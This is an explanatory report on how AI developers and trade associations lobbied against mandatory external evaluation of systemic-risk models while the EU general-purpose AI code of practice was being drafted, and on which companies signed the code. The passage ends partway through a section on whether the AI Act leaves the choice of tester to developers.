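# How AI developers lobbied on external evaluation in the EU general-purpose AI code of practice, and who signed it

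## The EU law, the code of practice and what signing it does

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. One of the code's three chapters covers only the most capable models. Developers that sign this chapter agree, with exceptions, to let qualified outsiders evaluate those models. Developers lobbied over that provision while independent experts drafted the code in 2024 and 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only one chapter.

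The code interprets duties that already exist in the AI Act, so the place to start is the Act.

### Which models carry systemic risk

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market by then, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained. Under the Act, a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market is the model's provider. A company can place a model on the market by selling access to it or, in some cases, by building it into its own product.

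Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out these basic duties in full.

A smaller group of models carries what the Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission describes this as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The code later specified four such risks that signatories must always assess. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation.

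A model can enter this group in two ways under the European Commission's *Article 51* text. It may have "high impact capabilities", which regulators judge with benchmarks and other technical tools, or the Commission may designate it because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. If training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the burden of proof is on the provider.

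A model with systemic risk is still classed that way if it is released under an open-source licence. The law exempts open-source models from some of the documentation duties only if they don't pose systemic risk.

The experts who wrote the code's safety and security chapter said they had assumed throughout that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties. Their statement is on the *Safety & Security Chapter* page of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. They gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models they had in mind. They also worried about the computing threshold, which applied to a handful of models when the Act passed but would apply to hundreds within a few years, according to estimates they cited. They urged the Commission to use its power to update the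 threshold.

### What the Act requires of their providers

The extra duties are in Article 55. Lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026, but Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the whole text, has Article 55 in its original wording. A provider of a model with systemic risk must do four things:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing;
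- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Adversarial testing, often called red-teaming, means deliberately trying to make a model do something harmful or bypass its safeguards. Article 55 requires it but does not specify who should do it, so its wording would allow a company's own staff to carry out every test.

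Lawmakers required outside assessors in the AI Act's rules for some "high-risk" systems, a separate category defined by use, but the chapter on general-purpose models contains nothing comparable. A provider of certain high-risk biometric systems must bring in a notified body, an officially designated outside assessor, if no harmonised standard or equivalent specification exists for it to follow.

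The preamble does mention external testing of general-purpose models. It consists of numbered recitals, which give the legislature's reasons for the articles that follow. According to the European Commission's text of *Recital 114*, the regulation should require providers to perform the necessary evaluations, particularly before a model first goes on the market, and to include adversarial testing, "also, as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing".

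On its face, the phrase treats outside testing as one of two acceptable routes, and "as appropriate" leaves open when a provider should use it. Supporters of more external evaluation can still argue that in some cases only external testing is appropriate, and developers and their critics later disagreed over this. The issue arose in the first draft of the code, which included a measure on independent expert testing before release. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*, a news report on that draft, noted that the Act did not yet provide for such audits and contrasted the new measure with the weaker wording of Recital 114.

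*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide from the compliance company Holistic AI, states the usual rule that a recital has no binding force by itself, though courts and regulators use it to interpret the articles. The AI Office could therefore cite Recital 114 when it interprets "model evaluation" in Article 55, but it could not penalise a company for breaching Recital 114 itself, which imposes no duty.

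### Three kinds of testing

Much of the argument about the code makes sense only if the reader distinguishes between three arrangements that are all called testing or evaluation.

The developer's own staff carry out internal testing. They know the model best and have the fullest access to it, but their employer wants to release it.

In external evaluation, the developer engages qualified outsiders, who might come from a specialist company, a university or a government institute. The developer keeps a good deal of control because it picks the evaluators and negotiates with them how much access they get and for how long. The code asks signatories to use this arrangement, which was the subject of the lobbying.

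Evaluation by the AI Office works differently, because the regulator initiates it. Under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the information already requested from the provider is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. It may also request access to the model through an application programming interface (API, a channel through which other software can use the model) or by other technical means. This can include access to source code. A provider that fails to give access risks a fine.

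Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says the AI Office can first demand documents, including technical documentation and reports on the model, and can conduct its own evaluation if those prove insufficient or the scientific panel raises an alert. Before requesting access to the model, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate models but does not require it to, either before or after release. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* page dates the start of this power to 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began.

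Both the outside evaluators a developer hires and the experts the Commission appoints under Article 92 are called "independent", so the two are easy to confuse. The Article 92 experts answer to the Commission, and the developer has no say in choosing them. A company could accept the Commission's power to appoint these experts and still object to a general expectation that it hire outside evaluators before each major release.

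### How the code came about

Article 55 is short, and phrases such as "state of the art" give engineers little practical guidance. The legislature left the detail to codes of practice. Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting of these codes, which should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It may invite national authorities and providers, the companies the rules govern, to take part in the drafting. Civil society organisations, industry, academics and independent experts may support the process.

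The same article set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could issue common rules itself through an implementing act, a binding measure it adopts under the scrutiny of member states.

Commission officials did not hold the pen. The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, with experience in industry, academia and policymaking, and they drafted the code through four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with models that carry systemic risk: how to assess the risks, how to reduce them by technical means, and how a company should govern itself while doing so. They published three drafts and a final text:

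- 14 November 2024: first draft
- 19 December 2024: second draft
- 11 March 2025: third draft
- 10 July 2025: final code

The final text came out ten weeks after the legal deadline and about three weeks before the providers' duties took effect. It has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models and correspond to Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter, by far the longest, corresponds to Article 55 and contains the provision on external evaluation. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, this chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers whose models carry systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance.

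### What a signature does

Signing is voluntary. A company signs by sending a completed form to the AI Office, and it can sign only some of the chapters. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

The European Commission lists 21 signatories besides xAI, from Google and OpenAI to small European firms. That number is a poor measure of how many companies have taken on external evaluation, because the Safety and Security chapter in practice applies only to signatories with a systemic-risk model.

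Signing the code gives a provider a recognised way to prove that it follows the law. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that demonstrate compliance in other ways. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code consistently.

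Signing the code does not give a company a "presumption of conformity", although some accounts say it does, including a July 2025 CSET explainer that called the presumption a strong incentive to sign. In EU product law, the term means that authorities must start from the assumption that a company following a harmonised standard complies with whatever the standard covers. Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act attach the presumption to harmonised standards, not to codes. Recital 41 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and says they do not grant a presumption of conformity. Following the code gives a signatory good evidence of compliance, but the AI Office can still question that evidence.

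The 2026 regulation also took away the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act and so give it general validity across the EU. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. Article 55(2) still contains the words "approved code of practice", a leftover from the earlier arrangement, but the same Recital 41 confirms that providers should be able to rely on a code that has passed the adequacy assessment. (For the systemic-risk duties it cites Article 54(2), evidently a slip for 55(2).)

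The AI Act's duties bind every provider within its scope, whether or not it signs the code. A non-signatory whose model carries systemic risk must still evaluate it, test it adversarially, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The AI Office has the same powers over that company as over any signatory. These powers go beyond fines. Recital 164 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, mentions requests to reduce a risk and measures to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

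Refusing to sign changes how a company shows that it complies with the law. Under Article 55(2), a provider that neither adheres to the code nor complies with a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission judges whether they are adequate. The article does not define "adequate". CSET expected the code to serve as an informal benchmark for the depth and rigour that the regulator would look for from companies that do not follow it.

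This uncertainty matters most for external evaluation, because the code asks for it and Article 55 does not mention it. The Act's wording leaves room for a non-signatory to argue that thorough internal testing satisfies the law, and for the AI Office to answer that evaluation "reflecting the state of the art", read together with Recital 114, sometimes calls for outside evaluators.

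## How developers could influence the drafting

Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, so the thirteen experts who drafted the code had to decide how far it should ask for them. Developers could make their case to these experts in a process that about 1,000 people joined, and in workshops that only developers could attend. They could also lobby the Commission, national governments and, if they were American, the US government.

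### The plenary and the surveys

The European Commission (2024) called for participants in the summer of 2024. Developers could apply, as could other businesses, civil society groups, rightsholders and academics. Everyone the AI Office accepted joined a plenary, which met only online and split into the four working groups. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

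Participants could comment on each draft in writing. The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Deadlines were short. The second draft came out six days before Christmas, with comments due by 15 January 2025. Participants had from 11 to 30 March to comment on the third, according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Short deadlines are easier to meet for a company with a large policy team than for a charity with one person following the process.

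Accounts of the meetings differ. The European Commission wrote that participants could give verbal feedback, question the chairs and answer polls. Participants described a more limited role to Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying and investigated the drafting with another campaign group, LobbyControl. According to the group's *Coded for Privileged Access*, people had to submit questions beforehand through an online platform where others could vote for them, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves, and anyone who wanted to speak about a document had to apply for a slot, sometimes before the document was released. Both accounts can be true if "verbal feedback" meant a few slots booked in advance.

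### Workshops for developers only

In its call, the Commission also promised developers, as "the main addressees of the Code", dedicated workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs in every drafting round, in addition to their places in the plenary. It offered nobody else such workshops at that stage.

The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, so developers could discuss the content with the drafters three weeks before the first draft came out. The agenda in the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) included systemic risk assessment, which includes external evaluation. The chairs were to lead the discussion with questions, some based on the companies' earlier written submissions. By late March 2025, the timetable in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed a fourth round.

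These discussions were the most direct route to the drafters, but they have the thinnest public record. They took place under Chatham House rules, which let participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised to send high-level minutes to the whole plenary, but sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that they never received them. Even if the minutes had arrived, they would not have shown which company asked for what, because of the rules.

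As well as meeting developers outside the plenary, the chairs presented their work to national experts on the AI Board and to members of the European Parliament in November and December 2024. Member states later had their own workshops. The Commission announced workshops for civil society groups, and for businesses that build on the models, only when it published the third draft in March 2025. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a fundamental rights organisation, told Corporate Europe Observatory that by then the organisers said only minor changes were still possible.

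### Private meetings, ministries and trade associations

Companies could also lobby the Commission directly. Google complained to it about the drafting process in a private meeting in January 2025. On the other side, civil society organisations sent an open letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, and the European Writers' Council sent her a private complaint about what it called a "rushed procedure".

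National governments were worth lobbying because their representatives on the AI Board would help to assess the finished code. Google and Microsoft each sent confidential papers to member states. BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, wrote to the Swedish ministry responsible for AI policy. Several developers also wrote a joint response to the second draft, the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, in which they thanked the chairs for considering their earlier concerns. It is marked "confidential" on its first page but is now public in the German parliament's lobby register. Because of leaks and lobby registers, outsiders know more about what companies wrote to governments than about what those companies told the chairs in the workshops.

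Trade associations worked mostly in public. Eight digital lobby groups complained to the Commission in early January 2025 that the code would add requirements the AI Act did not contain, according to Stieffatre's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”* (2025). Later that month, technology, security and small-business associations raised concerns in Orgalim's *Joint Industry Statement on the Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025). Twelve associations judged the third draft "encouraging - but still insufficient", according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. A copy of what seems to be their letter, from the Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic (2025), has 15 signatories, including national technology associations from Germany, France and the Netherlands. A company that belonged to one of these groups could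 lobby on the same draft in its own name, in a joint paper with competitors and through its association.

### Did developers have privileged access?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published their investigation at the end of April 2025, while the chairs were working on the final text. They had interviewed people involved in the process and analysed lobbying papers, some of them leaked. They concluded that large technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had used them to obtain a much weaker code.

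Their main evidence on access is a list of organisations invited to the developers' workshops. It included 15 US companies, "nearly half of the total", so the full list must have had a little over 30 names. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were invited, as were European developers such as Mistral AI. About 350 other organisations took part in the drafting without access to these workshops. The list does not show who attended or what they said.

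Google, by contrast, complained at its January meeting with the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the developers. It was right about the numbers, since developers were fewer than a tenth of the organisations involved. Corporate Europe Observatory called this reading superficial, and it does leave out the workshops, where the small group of developers could directly question the chairs who were writing the text. This may well have given them more influence than the much larger group of other participants, who voted on which questions the chairs answered.

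The Commission rejected the accusation. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "no one received any 'structural favouring'" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Euronews). The claim about channels is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own call for participants, which set up a channel for developers alone. The Commission could have defended itself better by pointing out that it had announced the workshops openly before the drafting began, and that the people who will have to carry out a measure are the obvious ones to ask whether it can be done.

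Some critics of the industry accept part of that defence. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement might be a compromise, because the Commission had also included civil society, which the AI Act did not require. In *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (2025), Caroli and Uuk called the separate workshops "understandable" but objected that civil society did not get the same treatment. Outside the two camps, Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) recorded complaints of privileged access, praise for the inclusiveness of the process, and the objection that its pace and technical content made it hard to follow.

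The investigators' most concrete evidence that developers influenced the drafting, rather than just having access to it, concerns discrimination. In their papers to member states, Google and Microsoft both argued, in identical words, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move from the list of risks that developers must assess to a list of optional ones. The third draft made that change. The shared wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated their positions in detail or copied from a common source, such as a trade association's draft. It is weaker evidence that they caused the change, because the chairs had many other submissions and have not said which ones persuaded them. The change also does not bear directly on external evaluation.

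The investigators also raised questions about the consultants who supported the AI Office. The Commission had hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS, which organised meetings and, according to insiders, reviewed or summarised some of the written submissions. Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which works with several large developers, and CEPS counts Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying corporate members. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. The investigators gave no example of a consultant favouring some submissions over others, though a consultant who summarises hundreds of them could in principle do so. Christoph Demmke, a professor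 of public management whom they consulted, said that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest, though he thought them politically problematic.

The investigation calls for some caution because the groups that wrote it exist to challenge corporate lobbying, and several of their sources are anonymous. The people quoted come mostly from civil society and authors' organisations. The investigation includes no interview quotes from chairs or developers' employees, so the companies appear only through their papers and public statements. Its claims about access are the best supported, because the Commission's own announcements confirm the separate workshops and the late invitation to civil society. The claim that companies won "a much weaker Code" depends on the groups' view of what the code should have been.

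An anonymous representative of an AI governance non-profit said that the industry had pushed back on external evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". This deserves more weight than most anonymous remarks because the speaker was complaining about industry lobbying and had no obvious reason to play down this part of it. BusinessEurope also called copyright the "make or break" chapter in its paper for the Swedish ministry. Still, the copyright rules affect every developer of general-purpose models, while the rules on external evaluation affect only a handful. Those few could care a great deal about external evaluation and still lobby less in total than the whole industry did on copyright. The remark also predates the last two months of drafting.

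### Why a refusal to sign mattered

Developers had bargaining power because the code was voluntary and the Commission wanted their signatures. Only a handful of companies would fall under the chapter on systemic risk. If several of the largest did not sign, the AI Office would have to judge each one's method of compliance separately, and the code would lose much of its purpose.

Trade associations said openly that developers might not sign the code. In December 2024 CCIA Europe (2024), which represents large technology companies, warned that developers' adherence was "seriously at risk without major improvements in the next draft". In May 2025 EuroISPA (2025) and other associations wrote that the code could "deter participation" unless the drafters changed it.

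Commission officials gave developers reason to think this would work. An AI Office official told Kroet (2025) that it was important for companies to sign. In late June the AI Office was preparing a workshop to persuade them, with the "benefits of signing the Code" on the agenda, according to an internal document seen by Euronews (2025). A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, so the drafters would give them "enough to get them to sign".

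Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, thought the Commission had put itself in this position. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), they argued that some in the EU had made signatures "the currency of the Code's success", which allowed developers to dilute the text by threatening not to sign.

The threat not to sign had limits. A developer that refused would lose a convenient way to prove compliance and would still have the same legal duties. At that time the Commission could also have given the code general validity through an implementing act, even if no developer signed, and Nemitz and Oueslati urged it to remember this. But a code that the main developers had rejected would look like a failure for the Commission. Each side's bargaining power depended on which of them minded a refusal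 more, and the Commission seems to have minded a good deal in early 2025, when European leaders were constantly talking about competitiveness.

### The warnings of February 2025

Meta and Google used this leverage publicly in the days before the AI Action Summit in Paris, when the second draft was the latest version.

On 4 February Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global policy, said at a company event in Brussels that the draft went beyond the AI Act with rules that were "frankly, unworkable". He added that Meta "wouldn't sign up to the current draft", as quoted in *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive* (Kroet, 2025). According to Stieffatre, he also complained of "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models". Meta released its main models openly at the time. His wording left room for Meta to sign a different text, so his refusal was a negotiating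 position at this stage.

Google went less far, but it objected more directly to external evaluation while it was still deciding whether to sign. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, told Politico that the code was a "step in the wrong direction". According to Turner's summary of the interview in *EU’s AI Rules Facing Big Tech Backlash Ahead of Paris Summit*, Walker singled out the provisions on copyright and third-party model testing, and hinted that Google's decision to sign could depend on discussions at the Paris summit.

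At the summit Virkkunen promised that the code would not create "any extra burden", a remark that Corporate Europe Observatory linked to the two companies' criticism. The new Commission had made simpler rules a priority before either company spoke, though the timing is consistent with a link. The third draft was due in mid-February and appeared on 11 March. Industry bodies were still dissatisfied, and their complaints included copyright, transparency and "burdensome" external risk assessments, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Members of the European Parliament who had helped to shape the AI Act feared instead that the Commission was about to weaken the rules under pressure from US companies and the Trump administration, Fortune (2025) reported in late March.

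### The US Mission's letter

On 25 April, Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025) reported in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* that the US government's Mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments to argue against adopting the code in its current form. The Commission confirmed that it had received the letter.

The letter is not public, and outsiders know its contents only through people who spoke to journalists. One of them told Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli (*Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*) that the Mission found the code excessively burdensome and had offered EU officials the help of its technology experts. Another version of the story, Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025), added that the Mission wanted the EU to suspend the introduction of the whole AI Act until it had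 dealt with American concerns. Neither version mentions external evaluation among those concerns.

It is unclear whether the companies asked for the letter. In February Kaplan had said that the US administration was ready to defend American technology companies and that Meta would "make sure that they understand what we experience". His remarks show that Meta meant to lobby Washington about European rules, but not that Meta or any other developer prompted this letter, and the administration had its own reasons to oppose EU technology regulation. Corporate Europe Observatory went further and wrote that Big Tech had "weaponised" the US government, but its evidence is a series of hostile American statements and measures, including the letter, and does not show who asked for them.

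In early May the AI Office official told Kroet that US firms remained "very proactive" in the drafting and that their attitude had not changed with the new administration. The official blamed the missed 2 May deadline on requests to keep the consultations open longer, and did not mention American pressure.

### The last weeks and the letters asking for a delay

Written comments on the third draft closed on 30 March, and the final text came out more than three months later. Less is on record about this period than about any other. Caroli and Uuk wrote that the experts and the AI Office spent the last two months trying to accommodate the industry's concerns as far as possible. Nemitz and Oueslati claimed that a few leading US companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. That would be a more serious advantage than the workshops, which the Commission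 had announced publicly. But Nemitz and Oueslati did not name the companies or describe any meeting, and their article was an opinion piece against the lobbying. Uuk is not neutral either, since he works for the Future of Life Institute, which took part in the drafting, and is quoted in the Corporate Europe Observatory investigation.

Meanwhile some European companies had switched from asking for a better code to asking for more time. In a letter on 30 June, 33 startup founders and investors called the code "incomplete" and said that companies could not comply with rules that did not yet exist in workable form. On 3 July the heads of 46 European companies asked for a two-year pause on the duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Caroli and Uuk, who described both letters, noted that Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI had signed the second, although he had said three months earlier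 that regulation was not Europe's problem.

This second letter became known by its slogan, "Stop the Clock". According to TipRanks, Kaplan cited it later in July when he announced that Meta would not sign the code, and said 44 companies had signed the letter, including Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP. Most of the companies he listed are better known for using AI than for developing the most advanced models, so the letter is poor evidence of what those developers wanted on external evaluation. But the pause it demanded would have postponed the external evaluation duty along with the others.

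When the final code appeared, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the Commission had refused to delay enforcement at that time. The AI Office had already shown participants an overview of the final text at the closing plenary on the day of the second letter. It published the code a week later, and the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August as planned.

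## What developers asked for on external evaluation, and the replies

Companies that lobby the German parliament or government have to file their main position papers in a public register, the Lobbyregister. It is a good source on what developers wanted from the external evaluation provision, because little is public about the workshops and the written surveys were confidential. In its survey on the first draft, the European Commission promised to keep answers confidential and asked participants to rate each measure, from "should be removed in its entirety" to "close to where it needs to be", and to explain each rating in up to 2,000 characters. The chairs could read the answers of every developer that filled in the survey, but outsiders see only what participants publish themselves.

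Google's German subsidiary filed six papers on the code, according to its entry in the register, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2024). It sent the longest, at 102 pages, to the Economy Ministry on 15 January 2025, the last day for comments on the second draft. Microsoft's subsidiary filed seven papers between December 2024 and October 2025 under its entry on the AI Act, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2024). Several of these papers, from both companies, are five pages or shorter. Companies write such short papers for officials with little time, so they are a better guide to a company's priorities than to its full list of requests.

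### Google's two sentences

On 17 February 2025, while the code was in its second draft, Google sent the German Finance Ministry a two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*. Most of it concerns copyright, disclosure and trade secrets, but Google also objected that "mandatory third-party risk assessments" contradicted the Act's risk-based approach, could expose sensitive intellectual property and could create bottlenecks. Google listed this objection under "Scope Creep", alongside copyright rules that it thought went beyond the law.

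The next sentence reads, in full, "Independent testing should be preferred." Its meaning is unclear, because independent testing normally means testing by outsiders, which Google seemed to have just rejected. Google may have been willing to let outsiders test the model but not review its whole risk analysis, two things the drafts grouped together as "external assessment". Or it may have meant testing that a developer carries out on its own. The first reading would make Google's position much milder than the rest of the paragraph suggests. Kent Walker's remarks before the Paris summit also count against that reading, since he complained specifically about third-party model testing.

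Google sent a one-page German version, *AI Act Code of Practice*, to members of the Bundestag on the same day, but it has no counterpart to the puzzling sentence. In it, Google criticised compulsory risk assessments by third parties "at every development step" (in translation). That makes the second draft sound very demanding, and developers did not repeat the claim in a much more detailed critique of the same draft, which Google sent to another ministry a week later. Google did not suggest replacement wording in either of its short papers.

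### The developers' joint paper

That detailed critique is the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, the joint response to the second draft. Google sent it to the Ministry for Digital and Transport on 25 February. The companies that endorsed it called themselves only providers of general-purpose models, so the paper does not show where OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon or Mistral AI stood. The companies noted that it might not fully cover everyone's views.

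Microsoft probably contributed to the joint paper. One of the paper's sentences, about the risks of overly detailed technical documentation, also appears word for word in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a two-page paper that Microsoft had sent to the Economy Ministry on 10 February. Both papers may instead have taken the sentence from an earlier source.

The companies wanted external assessment to be optional in every case. They proposed that the code should encourage it only when a developer meets both of these criteria:

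- The developer lacks the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for example because the assessment requires information that is sensitive for national security.
- The developer cannot provide enough evidence that the model poses no additional risk compared with systemic-risk models already on the EU market.

They also suggested limiting the second criterion to "substantial" additional risk.

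Because a developer would have to meet both criteria, the code would encourage external assessment only for developers that cannot test their own models. Suppose a company with a large safety team develops a model clearly more dangerous than anything on the market. The company has its own experts, so it would not meet the first criterion, and the code would not even encourage it to bring in outsiders.

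The companies used their strongest language about access. The second draft provided for "white-box" access, which lets evaluators examine a model's internals, including its weights (the numbers it learns in training that determine its behaviour), and "grey-box" access, which gives a partial view of the internals. The companies called these measures, together with "non-restrictive" access for evaluators, "a red line" because of the possible effects on security and intellectual property. They wanted evaluators to work only through an API, which would let them send the model inputs and read its outputs but not examine its internals.

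Developers also asked that evaluators not be allowed to publish their results, arguing that publication could discourage developers from cooperating. They were willing to commit to considering external reports, but not to reporting disagreements with them. They did not want to justify their choice of evaluators in the Model Report, the document in which a signatory reports to the AI Office on a model's risks and safeguards, though they would give reasons if the AI Office asked. If all these changes were made, an evaluator could find a serious problem, fail to convince the developer and be unable to tell the public, and the AI Office might not learn of the disagreement either.

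### Microsoft's requests in February and April

In its two-page February paper, Microsoft objected to the terms on which external evaluators would work, though not to external assessment itself. Under the second draft, developers were to give evaluators, on request, enough time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access. Microsoft wrote that this went far beyond "still-evolving norms", under which companies let selected assessors use a model before or after release, subject to strict guidelines and confidentiality.

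Microsoft asked the chairs to recognise other ways of involving outsiders after release, such as external research, responsible disclosure and bug bounties. In responsible disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the company privately so that it can fix the flaw before others learn of it. A bug bounty is a reward for finding a flaw. Both can uncover problems that a company missed. But because they depend on what people happen to look for, and under Microsoft's proposal would apply after release, they are a supplement to a planned evaluation before release and a poor replacement for one.

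Microsoft asked for more in April. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, five pages that it sent to the Economy Ministry on 8 April 2025, it recommended that the code encourage external assessment but not require it, either before or after release. Before release, the code should encourage it when three conditions hold:

- The model poses additional risks compared with existing systemic-risk models.
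- The developer lacks sufficient internal expertise to assess the relevant risks.
- The developer can find qualified external assessors.

Microsoft joined these conditions with "and", so all three would have to hold. The first two closely follow the joint paper, with one difference that favours developers. The joint paper would require a developer to have evidence that its model adds no risk, whereas Microsoft did not specify who has to show whether a model adds risk. The third condition was new and would exempt a developer that could not find a qualified evaluator.

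In a passage of the paper about a different subject, Microsoft asked the chairs to remove Measure II.11.1, which is the number it had used earlier for external assessment before release. This looks like a mistake, because Microsoft is unlikely to have proposed conditions for a measure it wanted to delete.

Microsoft wanted the third draft to put less emphasis on giving evaluators white-box and grey-box access and specific data, computing power or other resources. It suggested that outsiders could instead contribute to the company's own tests. It also wanted looser wording on evaluators' qualifications, arguing that no standards yet existed for judging evaluators and that early criteria might exclude good people with unusual backgrounds. It raised the same objection to the draft's qualifications for companies' internal evaluation teams, which gave a PhD as one example.

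In the joint paper, developers had asked that evaluators have relevant expertise, strong security and confidentiality, and "genuine impartiality and objectivity", and that they respect trade secrets. By April, however, Microsoft was arguing that qualified evaluators were scarce and that nobody could yet say in general terms who was qualified. The two claims are compatible, since people can often recognise expertise without being able to define it. But combined with the third condition, they would have let each developer decide for itself whether a qualified evaluator existed.

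### Trade associations

The German internet industry association eco, which has about 1,000 member companies, made much the same case in public. Its *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) called mandatory external assessment "of particular concern". It argued that the draft went beyond the Act, that giving auditors extensive insight into a model could compromise trade secrets and security, and that developers already had the necessary expertise and their own interest in reducing risks.

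In May, EuroISPA, CCIA Europe and eight other associations published *Putting Simplification into Action* (2025). They gave several examples of requirements they considered too complex, too burdensome and outside the Act. The first was "mandatory involvement of third parties in risk assessments", a phrase developers had used in their joint paper three months earlier. The associations and the developers were clearly asking for the same thing, though the shared phrase proves little because it is ordinary lobbying language.

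Other parts of the industry seem to have cared less about external evaluation. *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025), an April letter from fifteen mostly national associations, published by the Czech industry confederation, complained about heavy requirements but never mentioned external evaluation. Its more specific complaint was about legal uncertainty for firms that modify other companies' models. Few of the associations' members were likely to train a model with systemic risk, so a duty to have such models evaluated would hardly affect them.

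### Does the Act leave the choice of tester to developers?

The developers argued mainly from the wording of Article 55 and Recital 114, neither of which plainly requires outside testers. Microsoft concluded that mandatory external assessment "goes beyond the scope of the AI Act", and eco read the recital as making it optional. eco also argued on democratic grounds that, because legislators had negotiated the Act as a balance between different interests, any additions should go through a legislative procedure. On this view, thirteen appointed experts had no authority to add a duty that Parliament and the member states had left out.

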